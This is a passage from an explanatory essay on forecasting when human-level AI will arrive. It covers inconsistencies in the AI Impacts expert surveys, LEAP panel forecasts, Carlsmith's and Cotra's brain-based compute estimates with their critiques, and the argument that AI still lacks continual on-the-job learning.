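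The individual answers show how serious the inconsistency is. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data for AI Impacts. Half of the respondents gave the probability that the event would happen within a fixed number of years. On average, they gave HLMI a 35% chance of happening within 20 years, and FAOL 12%. On a literal reading, FAOL should be at least as likely as HLMI. If every respondent had answered both questions, their FAOL answers would have averaged about 22 points below their HLMI answers. One person's two answers can differ by at most 100 points, so at least 22% of respondents would have had to contradict themselves. They had no chance to notice this, because nobody saw both questions.

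The gap in years depends on the probability being compared. In 2023, the combined forecasts reached 10% in 2027 for HLMI and in 2037 for FAOL, a gap of only ten years. Someone planning for the possibility of early AI would therefore find the answers to the two questions much less contradictory than someone comparing median dates.

### Testing the explanations

Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so people who answered the FAOL question may have allowed for wars or other disasters that would delay AI. This difference probably accounts for little of the gap between the forecasts. If it were the main reason, the two sets of probabilities would be similar in the near term and diverge as the risk of disaster accumulated. But the average probability of FAOL within ten years is already only a third of that for HLMI (6% against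 18%), and the ratio is about the same at 20 years. Disruption alone could explain this only if respondents saw a two-in-three chance of a disaster that stops AI progress in the first decade, and almost no further risk in the second.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues suggest that respondents may think of physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks. Respondents might also think of jobs in which customers want a human, despite the instruction to ignore that advantage. The survey offers some evidence on both ideas, because it asked the FAOL group to name an occupation among the last to become fully automatable. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77, healthcare practitioners with 56, management with 49, and arts, entertainment and sport with 39. If respondents had mainly been worried about physical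 work or human appeal, we would expect more of them to name builders, carers and priests. But AI researchers may find it easiest to think of difficulties in their own line of work, and the healthcare and arts categories could include surgeons and actors, who would fit the two explanations.

People may also imagine a task as something short and self-contained, such as translating a contract. A job also involves finding out what needs doing, remembering what was decided last month and dealing with unexpected problems. These are tasks too, and HLMI includes them, but a respondent who overlooked them would give too early a date for HLMI. In 2023, respondents put solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, 27 years away, but put HLMI, which should include that ability, 24 years away. This may reflect the same oversight, but the three-year difference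 is weak evidence because only about 250 people answered each question about a specific task.

Some respondents may have dated the *adoption* of AI in every occupation, contrary to the instruction. Grace, Stewart and colleagues raise this possibility partly because of what they saw in testing, when AI Impacts asked people to talk through their answers aloud. If this misreading is common, the FAOL date is partly a forecast of adoption.

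The earlier questions in the FAOL block seem at least as likely to matter. Before estimating a date for FAOL, respondents estimated when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated and estimate a date for that too. So they had just written down a late date when they reached the FAOL question, and their answer could not sensibly be earlier. People who answered the HLMI question were not asked about these jobs first.

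The data don't show whether the gap between HLMI and FAOL dates comes from thinking about hard cases or from the word "occupation", because everyone who answered the FAOL question had answered the questions about particular jobs first. AI Impacts could test this by putting the list of jobs before the HLMI question for some respondents and removing it from the FAOL block for others. If thinking about hard cases causes the gap, HLMI dates would become later when the list came first. If the word "occupation" causes it, FAOL dates would stay late without the list. AI Impacts has kept its wording almost unchanged since 2016 to make its surveys comparable, so it has reproduced the gap four times without explaining it. According to Portfolio, the team behind the latest survey still considers the reason unclear.

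Careless answers don't explain the gap between the FAOL and HLMI dates well. In the 2023 data, the mean estimate for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years away, presumably because a few people typed enormous numbers as a joke or to mean "never". But the median was 70 years, against 20 for HLMI, and a few absurd answers can't move a median that far. Careless people would also have ended up in both groups, where they would mostly add noise without making one group's dates later. Few people skipped questions either. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that, on average, 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. The two groups could each have answered thoughtfully and still contradicted each other, even though the blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls the 2023 survey "Full of Contradictions".

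Grace and colleagues also estimated the date by asking respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. This supports the earlier date a little. But many jobs need abilities from several areas of AI, and machines could not take over such a job until the slowest of those areas had reached human level.

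### From thousands of answers to one date

AI Impacts also split its respondents at random in a second way. It gave half of them a probability and asked for the number of years, and gave the other half a number of years and asked for the probability. These were the median answers in 2023:

| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
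| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

The same group of researchers appears to expect HLMI sooner when asked for a number of years than when asked for a probability. When AI Impacts asked how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 50% chance, the median answer was 20, but when it asked for the chance within 40 years, the median answer was also 50%. Curves fitted to the answers give a 50% date of 2040 for one form of the question and 2057 for the other. Grace and colleagues do not know which form gives more accurate forecasts, so they weight the two equally, which produces the published date of 2047.

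Each respondent supplies three pairs of years and probabilities. The researchers fit a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each respondent's three points, then average everyone's probabilities for each calendar year. The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

Fitting a gamma distribution to each respondent's answers sometimes distorts their views, because the distribution has only two adjustable numbers and generally can't pass through three points. One respondent gave the event a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve implied 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma distributions with more flexible curves that matched every answer exactly, and the combined forecasts hardly changed.

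The choice of average matters much more. Suppose five researchers give the chance of FAOL by 2080 as 0%, 0%, 5%, 95% and 100%. The mean is 40% and the median is 5%. The real FAOL answers for 2080 and 2100 are somewhat like this, as Adamczewski found one large cluster near zero and another near 100%. The HLMI answers were less polarised.

Averaging the forecasts of two opposed camps produces a curve that rises very slowly. In Adamczewski's rerun of the original method, the HLMI forecast reaches 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110. The FAOL forecast reaches the same levels in 2051, 2110 and 2843. Between 50% and 80%, the HLMI curve takes about two years to gain a percentage point, while the FAOL curve takes about 24. A small change in opinion can therefore move the FAOL date by decades, which may partly explain why it moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022 and then 48 years earlier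 by 2023. The date also depends on details of the calculation, since the rerun gives 2110 and the published date is 2116.

Some statisticians recommend averaging forecasts by multiplying their odds together and taking a root, because this gives more weight to confident forecasts. If one of two forecasters changes from 1% to 0.1% while the other stays at 10%, the ordinary mean falls only from 5.5% to about 5%, but the mean based on odds falls from 3.2% to 1%. Adamczewski could not apply this method to the survey because many respondents gave probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%, and one such answer can determine the result.

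He prefers to treat HLMI and FAOL as two versions of one question, give them equal weight and take the median probability for each year. This gives a 20% probability that all tasks or occupations will be automatable by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean, but he is more confident that summaries should show how much respondents disagree. For 2048, a quarter gave a probability below 1% and a quarter gave one above 60%.

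Combining the questions makes sense if they describe the same event and respondents' answers differed only because of the wording. But if many respondents took FAOL to mean adoption, 2073 combines dates for two different events and may not be a good forecast of either. Adamczewski responds that AI Impacts already combines two forms of question that give very different dates. He also worries that people will choose whichever result suits them. Among 20 papers that cited the 2023 survey, seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. A reader who knows the survey from citations has therefore probably seen 2047 but not 2116.

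### Forecasting what a panel will say

The Forecasting Research Institute uses a different form of question in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), its survey of April and May 2026 defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

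- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

This definition is looser than HLMI in some respects. It leaves out physical work, allows the system to fail at a tenth of the tasks in each job and accepts a higher price. For example, if Scholar's price halved every year from 2031, it would meet the institute's cost condition in about 2037, about three years before it cost as little as a worker paid $50 an hour. Scholar would still fail the skill condition, because an educated adult can't match a top professional in every occupation. A footnote in the institute's article describes the AGI question in terms of "top human performance", a higher standard than the 90th percentile, so even a careful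 reader could get the definition wrong.

The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of arrival before about 2039 and a 25% chance after 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047 under the same assumption.

Because the dates are conditional, experts give AGI roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), not 50%, and a 60% chance by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% between those years, perhaps around 2057. This date is approximate because it multiplies the medians of two separate sets of answers, but it is a fairer comparison with the HLMI date of 2042, which is unconditional.

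Wording is only one possible reason why a definition that excludes physical work gets a later date than HLMI, because the two surveys also used different people and took place 16 months apart. The same problem affects comparisons with looser definitions. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) covers a Cybernews survey of 103 researchers that defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Of those researchers, 22% thought AGI already existed and another 24% expected it within two years. The looser definition probably explains much of the difference, but the sample is small and only a randomised comparison could show how much.

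LEAP asks for the probability that more than half of its panel will *agree* that AGI exists, and for the year in which this will happen, rather than asking directly whether AGI will exist. The institute can settle this question by polling the panel, whereas nobody is likely to test a system in every non-physical occupation. But a respondent who expects AGI in 2040, and expects most of the panel to accept this only in 2045, should answer 2045.

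An earlier LEAP question caused a dispute over what such answers mean. In 2025 the institute asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would choose each of several scenarios as the best match for the state of AI in 2030. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose the "rapid" one. The institute's report presented this as a probability, and a critic in the comments on *Introducing LEAP* (2025) objected that respondents had not given probabilities. The institute then changed the report's wording.

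The objection is correct. One forecaster might be certain that AI progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of the panel to judge it rapid. Another might think there is a 23% chance of rapid progress, and that it would be so obvious that the whole panel would recognise it. Both would answer 23%, though they disagree about the future of AI. The 2026 question about AGI avoids this problem by asking for a probability, but the event being forecast is still a majority opinion.

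The same panel has also forecast AI's impact, without reference to what AI systems can do. The Technological Richter Scale, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 (the century), agriculture at level 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at level 10 (the epoch). LEAP asked panellists in the summer of 2025, and again nine months later, which level AI would reach by 2040. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. The share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely rose from 38% to 53%. Individual forecasts moved in both directions, with 15% of participants raising theirs by more than one level and 11% lowering theirs by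 more than one.

In the 2026 survey, experts gave an average probability of 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, which adds up to a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2040 if it starts at about the level of agriculture. Their answers to the AGI question imply only about a 20% chance by 2039. Part of the difference may come from comparing an average with a median, since a few very confident people can raise an average. But the answers are consistent, because AI could transform society before it outperforms top professionals in every non-physical occupation.

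## Judging the difficulty from brains and evolution

Surveys record when researchers expect a machine with an adult's abilities, but not why, so they reveal little about how hard it would be to build one. Some forecasters have tried to estimate the difficulty directly, starting from the human brain, the only thing known to have those abilities. It weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts, and nobody has found anything in it that breaks the laws of physics. Human-level cognition is therefore physically possible and doesn't take much matter or energy.

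Brains also suggest limits on how much computation a machine would need to think like a human. A brain has a finite number of cells that signal at a finite rate, a child becomes an adult in a few decades, and humans evolved from the first animals with neurons within a billion years. These facts give rough ceilings on the computation needed to run a mind, to educate one, and to discover the design from scratch. The argument assumes that a computer can reproduce whatever brains do that matters for thinking, which a few philosophers and physicists dispute. It also assumes that engineers can use computation about as well as nature did. Most of the disagreement among forecasters is about this second assumption.

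### Running a brain

Carlsmith (2020), a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for his Open Philanthropy report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough to do any cognitive task as well as a brain does, and he gives less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10²¹.

He relies mostly on counting the signals between brain cells, and goes through the arithmetic in a companion post, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to each other. A typical neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses each second. If it takes 1 to 100 FLOP to model the effect of each signal, modeling the whole brain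 takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He thinks this would probably also be enough to model learning and the slower chemical signals. One very detailed model of a single neuron would raise the total to about 10²¹, but neurons are also noisy and redundant, so less than 10¹³ might be enough.

Carlsmith checked this range by scaling up from parts of the nervous system that computers can already imitate. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that 10⁹ calculations per second could do the retina's job of detecting edges and motion. The brain is between a thousand and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares weight, neurons, synapses or energy use, so the whole brain would need 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second. But the retina does more than this, and scaling up from neural networks that predict its actual output gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. These estimates differ by up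 to eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten), so they are a weak check, and Carlsmith gives them little weight.

By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts could erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If every operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't perform more operations per second than that. Carlsmith finds this argument persuasive but not airtight.

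He compares his question to looking at an old bridge to find out how many bricks a new one would need. The number in the old bridge would be enough, but a better engineer might manage with fewer. Likewise, he estimates what would be enough for someone with the right software, not the minimum.

By his central estimate, computers that could run a mind were already affordable in 2020, when ten graphics chips costing about $100,000 in total could perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. But nobody had the software. In 1988 Moravec predicted that supercomputers would match the brain's computing power by 2010. By his own measure he was right, but no machine of 2010 could think like a person. Developers now produce AI software by training it, so the cost of training a mind may be a better guide to when one will exist than the cost of running one.

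### Cotra's anchors

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) uses Carlsmith's estimate to forecast when a developer could afford to train a single model that would be transformative once many copies of it were running. Ajeya Cotra defines transformative AI (TAI) in terms of economic growth, though a guide to her work by Epoch AI suggests that she would have used the same biological anchors with a somewhat different definition. Her model therefore estimates when AI will reach an economic threshold by comparing machines with human minds. It assumes that sufficiently capable AI would produce the required growth, which many economists doubt.

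Cotra does not know which biological process AI training most resembles, so she uses several and weights them. These are her median estimates of the training computation required with the methods of 2020:

| Anchor | What training is assumed to resemble | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A child growing into an adult | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short episodes | Training a brain-sized network, with feedback after seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
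| Genome | Training a network with as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium episodes | As above for a brain-sized network, with feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long episodes | The same, with feedback after months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | The activity of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
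| None of these | Something that takes even more computation | – | 10% |

The three neural-network anchors have 65% of the weight between them. For these, the calculation is roughly

training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per episode × number of episodes.

A second of experience is the time a model needs to take in as much as a person does in one second, which for reading is three or four words. Cotra assumes that each second requires 10¹⁶ FLOP. This is ten times her central estimate for the brain, because human inventions tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. A network using this much computation would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ weights if it were built like the networks of 2020. Results from those networks suggest that a network ten times as large needs about six times as many episodes.

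An episode is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the network has made it better or worse. This is about a second for predicting the next word, but could be years for running a company. At 32 seconds, the middle of the short range, an episode takes about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so 10³¹ FLOP is enough for around 30 trillion episodes. If each episode lasted nine hours, the same number of episodes would take a thousand times as much compute.

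Cotra was most uncertain about the length of the episodes. She expected that developers could automate a lot of customer service and routine programming with short episodes. But transforming the world might require a model that learns a complicated new skill over months, which Clerk can't do. Natural selection acted on that ability over whole human generations. To train it directly, developers would have to let a network spend months learning a job, judge the result, and repeat this trillions of times.

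Developers might avoid this by having the network imitate experts, by rewarding moves that people recognise as promising, or by training it on short steps of reasoning that it can chain together. Cotra's example is OpenAI's system for the video game Dota, which beat human players by looking ahead only about two minutes in games that last about 20 minutes. But she also shows how little anyone knew about the right average episode length. Suppose that 80% of training goes to skills that play out in one second, 80% of the rest to skills that take ten seconds, and so on up to about 32 years. The average is then about 15 minutes. If the share is 20% instead of 80%, the average is 4.4 years.

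The genome anchor also uses long episodes, but far fewer of them, because the human genome holds only about 750 million bytes. Cotra doubts that researchers could design such a compact network. As a test, she applies the idea to a mouse, whose genome is about the same size. If genome size determined the cost of training, a lab could have trained a mouse-like network to quickly learn new video games for about $2.25 million in 2020, but attempts to build systems that learn that quickly had not succeeded.

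For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumes that on average about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, each with a nervous system that, like a tiny worm's, performed 10,000 FLOP per second. Together they performed 10²⁵ FLOP per second, or 10⁴¹ FLOP over about 10¹⁶ seconds. By this estimate, evolution used as much computation in a hundredth of a second as DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft at a professional level. Cotra takes comparisons like this as a sign that engineers can do much better than evolution, though her estimate also assumes that suitable training environments are available, and anyone re-running evolution would have to build them.

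### When the computation becomes affordable

Cotra then projects three trends, which Epoch AI's guide summarises:

- The price of computation halves about every two and a half years, until it has fallen by a factor of a million.
- Better algorithms halve the computation required every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.
- Spending on the largest training run grows quickly until 2025 and then doubles every two years, until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the country with the largest economy.

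A rough calculation for the medium-episode anchor combines these trends. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP would have cost $300 quadrillion, thousands of times gross world product. If by 2025 a developer can spend $1 billion on one training run, computation costs a quarter of its 2020 price, and algorithms have improved for five years, the developer can still afford only about one 13-millionth of the computation it needs. After that, the three trends together narrow the gap by a factor of about 2.6 a year, so training becomes affordable 17 years later, in about 2042, on a budget of around $350 billion. For long episodes, the same calculation gives the early 2060s, because spending reaches its ceiling before then and can afterwards grow only as fast as GDP.

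Cotra does this for the full range of possibilities under each anchor and combines the results using the anchors' weights. According to Epoch AI, this gives a 10% chance that the computation is affordable by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050. When she released the work in September 2020, in a post titled *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the numbers were still very much in flux.

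### The lifetime anchor today

AI developers have already trained models with more compute than the simplest version of the lifetime anchor requires. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and a person takes about 10⁹ seconds (32 years) to become fully productive, then growing up takes 10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, or 20 lifetimes, and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ to train Grok 4 in 2025, or 500 lifetimes. Neither model fully matches an adult. Even GPT-5, which came out a month after Grok 4, scored 57 out of 100 on the ten-ability test.

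This is strong evidence against the idea that machine learning needs no more computation than a child does. The conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact estimate of the brain's computing speed. Even at 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, the top of Carlsmith's main range, a lifetime takes 10²⁶ FLOP, and training Grok 4 took about five times that.

Cotra adjusted this simple version because she thought machines would need about a thousand times as much computation as a child, partly because they already used far more experience. GPT-3 was trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar on the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes of play. Babies may also be born with useful expectations about faces, objects and language. This adjustment raised her median for the anchor to 10²⁷ FLOP. She then raised it to 10²⁸ by reducing the probability of amounts so small that, if they were enough, some company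 would presumably have profited from them already. Grok 4's training used less computation than either figure.

But her figures are for 2020 methods. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, as more recent estimates suggest, matching Grok 4's training with 2020 methods would have taken about 10²⁹ FLOP, ten times her adjusted median. The lifetime anchor should probably now get less than the 5% weight she gave it, though it isn't refuted, since half of its probability lies above the median.

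The problem may have been how GPT-4 learned, however, rather than the amount of computation. A child moves around, tries things and gets corrected, and the connections in its brain never stop changing, whereas GPT-4 learned mostly from text and its weights stopped changing when OpenAI released it. Another 500 lifetimes of the same training would not have let it remember last week's conversations. A model with no more computation might remember them if developers found a good way to keep updating its weights. Passing the anchor therefore shows that a childhood's worth of computation was not enough with the methods developers used, but not how much more they need, or whether they need more at all.

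### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, rejects the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argues that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that we can infer almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other uses. For example, a brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts.

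Yudkowsky illustrates the point about algorithms with the game of Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016. If better algorithms halve the computation required every two and a half to three years or so, the methods of 2006 should have needed only about 8 to 16 times as much computation to play as well. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review of the dispute by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes Yudkowsky's challenge to anyone who believes this to try it. The attempt would almost certainly fail, because researchers in 2006 were only beginning to learn how to train networks with many layers.

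Yudkowsky expected transformative AI sooner than Cotra did, because he thought researchers would keep looking for new methods and would probably find better ones before 2050.

Part of the objection from the Go example concerns Cotra's number rather than her method. If algorithms improve threefold each year, they became about 59,000 times more efficient between 2006 and 2016, instead of 16 times, and the challenge looks less absurd. But the rest of the objection remains, because no amount of extra computation helps if nobody knows a method that can use it.

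Most of the forecast in Cotra's report doesn't require machines to learn as brains do. Her neural-network anchors use the brain only to set the size of the model, and she estimated the number of training episodes from how existing networks learn. She also checked her assumptions against animals. The assumptions implied that the models of 2020 should have been much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees, which she thought was not obviously wrong. This check is loose, since nobody has a good way to compare a language model with a mouse. She accepted that researchers might find other routes to transformative AI.

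In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky calls Cotra's method the best available but not especially trustworthy. In a follow-up for sceptical readers, he argues that it bounds the date of transformative AI without pinpointing it. On his blog, Cold Takes, he also lists conclusions that need fewer assumptions. He expects that developers will probably have models comparable in size to the human brain for the first time within about a decade, and that within this century they will probably be able to afford the training runs implied by even Cotra's most expensive anchors. The evolution anchor alone gives about a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2100.

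An upper limit on the cost is a good reply to someone who thinks human-level AI is centuries away. It's a weaker reply to Yudkowsky, who thought 2050 was too late, because it doesn't rule out an early date. Cotra also published a full set of probabilities, including only about 8% before 2030, which is a much stronger claim than an upper limit. Karnofsky acknowledges that even the upper limit holds only if developers can give the model a huge number of tries at the key task. For something like original research, this may be prohibitively difficult however much computation they can buy.

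### Whether evolution was lucky

A selection effect also weakens the argument that evolution sets an upper limit on the difficulty of building AI. The argument is that engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce human-level intelligence because blind natural selection did. But only beings whose evolution produced intelligence can make this argument. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examine how much this weakens it in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012).

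Suppose that intelligent life evolves on either one suitable planet in ten or one in a trillion, and that the universe is large enough for it to evolve somewhere in both cases. Everyone who evolves this way will find that evolution produced intelligence on their own planet. We should therefore expect to observe our own existence in either case, so it seems to give us no reason to think that evolving intelligence is easy.

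This matters for Cotra's estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP, which covers a single run of evolution on the one planet where we know it produced intelligence. If only one run in a thousand produces intelligence, someone repeating evolution blindly should expect to need about 10⁴⁴ FLOP. If only one in a trillion does, they should expect to need about 10⁵³ FLOP, far more than would be affordable this century under the model's assumptions.

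How far we should discount our own existence as evidence depends on an unsettled question about probability. Under the self-sampling assumption, we reason as if we were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist, and the two hypotheses about planets stay as likely as they were before. Under the self-indication assumption, we favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. This raises the odds of easy evolution over hard evolution by a factor of a hundred billion. One of the assumption's strange implications is that we should be almost certain, before looking through a telescope, that the universe is enormous.

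Shulman and Bostrom therefore look for evidence that the selection effect doesn't distort. Crows, octopuses, elephants and dolphins can all solve difficult problems, and none of them is our ancestor, so we would be here to ask the question even if they had all turned out stupid. Our last common ancestor with octopuses was probably a simple worm-like creature that lived more than 500 million years ago, so considerable intelligence has evolved at least twice from a simple start. This suggests that evolving clever animals from simple nervous systems doesn't require extraordinary luck. We can infer little from this about how neurons arose, or about the step from clever animals to people, which happened only once.

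The timing of evolution provides some evidence about that last step. Suppose intelligence requires several "hard steps", each so improbable that it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where all of them happen in time, the steps tend to be spread fairly evenly over the habitable period, however much they differ in difficulty. If Earth supports life for about five billion years and there were four hard steps, the typical gap is about a billion years. Humans diverged from chimpanzees only about six million years ago, which would be a very short time for a hard step, so if the model is right, the hard steps probably came much earlier.

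This helps the case for AI, because engineers don't need to repeat the early steps. They already have working artificial neurons, and methods for adjusting them that are far more directed than random mutation. But evolution still doesn't give a firm upper limit on the difficulty. A developer who starts from a network with a crow's abilities might still need luck, and nobody knows how much.

### What went wrong with the 2050 forecast

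In August 2022 Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040. One reason was that she had come to think AI able to do most AI research would be enough to start a transformation, and that developers might be able to train it with shorter episodes.

Other forecasters would have moved the date in the opposite direction. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* keeps Cotra's training requirements but replaces the model's other inputs with superforecasters' median forecasts of hardware prices, spending and algorithms from a tournament. The model then gives a date of around 2090.

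In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in 2026, Scott Alexander asks why the original forecast now looks about 20 years too late. Most of his numbers come from a review by John Crox, who in 2025 compared the model's inputs with Epoch AI's data. Real computation measures what developers bought for their largest training runs, and effective computation also counts the improvement in algorithms:

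| Growth per year | Model's expectation | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Real computation | 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective computation | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

(The 2.8 is the expected total divided by the expected algorithmic part.)

Alexander puts the distance from the AI of 2020 to human-level AI at about 12 orders of magnitude. Covering that distance would take 22 years at the expected rate and 12 at the actual rate. Correcting only the figure for algorithms reduces the 22 years to 13, while correcting only the figure for real computation reduces them to 18. Most of the error therefore came from the forecast of algorithmic progress.

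Cotra had said that she spent less time on this input than on any other. Her main source was a paper on image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two to three years, reasoning that researchers can improve a narrow benchmark more easily than a system that would transform the world. But even the unadjusted 16 months means that efficiency grows only 1.7 times a year. According to Alexander, later research found that measured progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and matching a 2012 image classifier was an easy task.

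*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that the distribution for training requirements spans more than 20 orders of magnitude. Cotra had concentrated on this input, which was natural because it was the most uncertain. But an error in a growth rate compounds every year, and she used a single best guess for each rate instead of a range. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, criticised the model for this in 2022 and correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than it assumed. The blogger Nostalgebraist had also warned that the forecast for algorithms was based on very little evidence, although his main complaint was that the model depended on chips continuing to get cheaper.

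Several of the model's assumptions have held up. Developers have improved AI mostly by using more computation, as Cotra expected. Her forecasts of spending and hardware prices were close, which is impressive given how few people in 2020 foresaw today's data centres. Researchers have been able to express better algorithms as a multiple of computation, and Alexander doesn't think any change since then is the sort of new paradigm Yudkowsky expected. He still credits Yudkowsky for arguing that AI would arrive before 2050, either because current methods worked quickly or because somebody found better ones.

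Alexander is less convincing about the anchors. He thinks the choice between them hardly matters, because the extreme ones cancel out and keeping only the most plausible ones barely changes the result. That is true of Cotra's weighted average, but short and long episodes differ by seven orders of magnitude, a gap that takes about 13 years to close at the growth rate she expected and seven at the actual one. He also rules out the anchor based on episodes of seconds because AI systems can already do tasks that take people hours. But Cotra's episodes describe how a model is trained, not how long a task it can do. If models trained largely on predicting the next word can do hours of work, that seems to be evidence for short episodes.

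Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, in which AI speeds up AI research, had a median of 2043. When Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into it, he got 2030. Alexander notes that this matches current opinion, but that's weak support, since many current forecasters look at the same growth rates and their forecasts can't be confirmed yet because AGI hasn't arrived. The corrected inputs also don't test the anchors themselves, though the next few years may. If Grok 4's training was worth about 10²⁹ FLOP by 2020 standards and growth continues at 10.7 times a year, the largest training runs will reach the medium-episode median of 3 × 10³⁴ in about 2030. If models trained at that scale still can't do an adult's work, the hypothesis Cotra thought most likely, a brain-sized network trained on hours of experience, will look much less likely.

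## Judging the difficulty from what AI still lacks

Forecasters who distrust comparisons with brains and evolution can instead list the abilities that adults have and existing AI systems lack, judge whether each needs a new idea or only more of what developers already do, and estimate when the last one will arrive. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reasoned roughly this way in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). He thought the main missing ability was learning on the job as a human employee does, and he gave even odds that AI would have it for all office work by 2032. He saw no obvious way to add it to current models, but seven years seemed long enough to find one, since OpenAI's first GPT model was only seven years old.

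Forecasters who derive a date from such a list assume, usually without saying so, that the list is complete, that its items are independent, and that abilities that were hard to build in the past will stay hard. Suppose a list has four items, each with an even chance of arriving within six years and a constant yearly chance until it arrives. If the items are independent, the chance that all four have arrived reaches 50% after about 16 years, so a forecaster at the end of 2026 would say 2042. If a single discovery would supply all four, the forecast would be 2032. The real items probably overlap, since a system that learned from its own experience could practise physical skills and find out how objects behave.

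An item missing from the list would add less than two years if it is like the other four, but one that takes 50 years would make the rest of the list irrelevant. Some obstacles may become visible only after developers have removed earlier ones. A list can also be too long, because AI may reach the forecaster's threshold without every ability an adult has.

### Learning on the job

Patel had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with podcast tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. He rated their work five out of ten, but he was more bothered that they never got better. His human editors had improved by noticing small things about what his audience liked, while a model would pick up his preferences during one session and lose them when it ended. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the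 next student written notes on what went wrong. Clerk has the same defect, since it forgets its corrections overnight.

According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 news article, the defect arises because a neural network spreads its knowledge across all its weights, so adjusting them to fit new material overwrites the old. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Brains seem to avoid it by dividing the work between the hippocampus, which quickly stores new memories in patterns that hardly overlap, and the neocortex, which changes slowly.

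Developers can work around the problem by using long inputs or searchable archives, mixing old material into the new training, or adding a small set of adjustable weights to a frozen model. These methods work for facts and small adjustments. Patel doubts that written summaries can convey the unspoken part of a skill. He found that even a programming assistant would undo a hard-won improvement because its summary of the session left out the reason for the change.

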